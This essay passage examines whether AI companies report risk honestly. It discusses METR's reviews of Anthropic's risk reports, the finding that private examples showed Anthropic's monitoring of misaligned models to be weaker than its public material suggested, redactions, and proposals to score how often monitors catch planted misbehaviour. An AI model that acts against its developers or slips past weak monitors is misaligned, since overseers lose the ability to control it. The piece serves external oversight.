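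Another of Bernanke's recommendations could make distortion harder to detect. He proposed that the Bank retire its "fan chart", in which shaded bands show how likely inflation is to end up in each range, and make more use of scenarios. The Bank can explain its reasoning better with scenarios than with coloured bands. But if it publishes them without probabilities, nobody can check its calibration as they could with the fan chart.

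### Letting an outsider look inside

An evaluator with access to confidential material can compare what an institution believes with what it publishes. METR, the group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, has come close to doing this at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models. The reports' main conclusions, such as that a risk is "very low", are in effect forecasts in words.

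METR (2026) reviewed one of these conclusions from February, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It did not accept Anthropic's case for the conclusion, which relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

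In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

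The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would have been too reassured about the monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or remove parts of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change their conclusions. Still, a veto creates a selection problem, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows. In mid-October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. It has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

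The best example of what such access can reveal came in November. In August Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the report's private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

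The public statement wasn't false, since it agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it left readers more certain than the company was, and "not yet" suggests a comfortable distance that the private figures didn't support. Whether this was distortion depends on why Anthropic chose the wording, which METR's comparison can't show. The difference still mattered, because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk had been low but that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

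METR accepted limits on what it could publish in exchange for this access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement where it previously had to trust Anthropic's.

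Evaluators have incentives too. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to soften conclusions that a company might not tolerate.

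Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small (about 35 employees), and powerless if the company withdrew its access. The reviews that followed were fairly critical, which counts against the idea that METR would approve whatever it saw. The redactions support the complaint that METR lacks power. A government inspector could demand evidence and publish it, but inspectors are slower to arrive and may understand the technology less well.

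Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a more basic difficulty is that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. An evaluator can hardly check whether a catastrophic risk is "low" if no catastrophe happens. Companies could add predictions that can be checked sooner, such as the share of deliberately planted misbehaviour their monitors will catch in the next three months. An evaluator could score these predictions and publish the results without revealing how the monitors work.

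Companies could also release redacted evidence after a delay, as the Federal Reserve does with its staff briefings. Information that would help a competitor in 2026 will probably be worth little to one by 2031, but readers could still use it to check whether the company had described its own estimates fairly.
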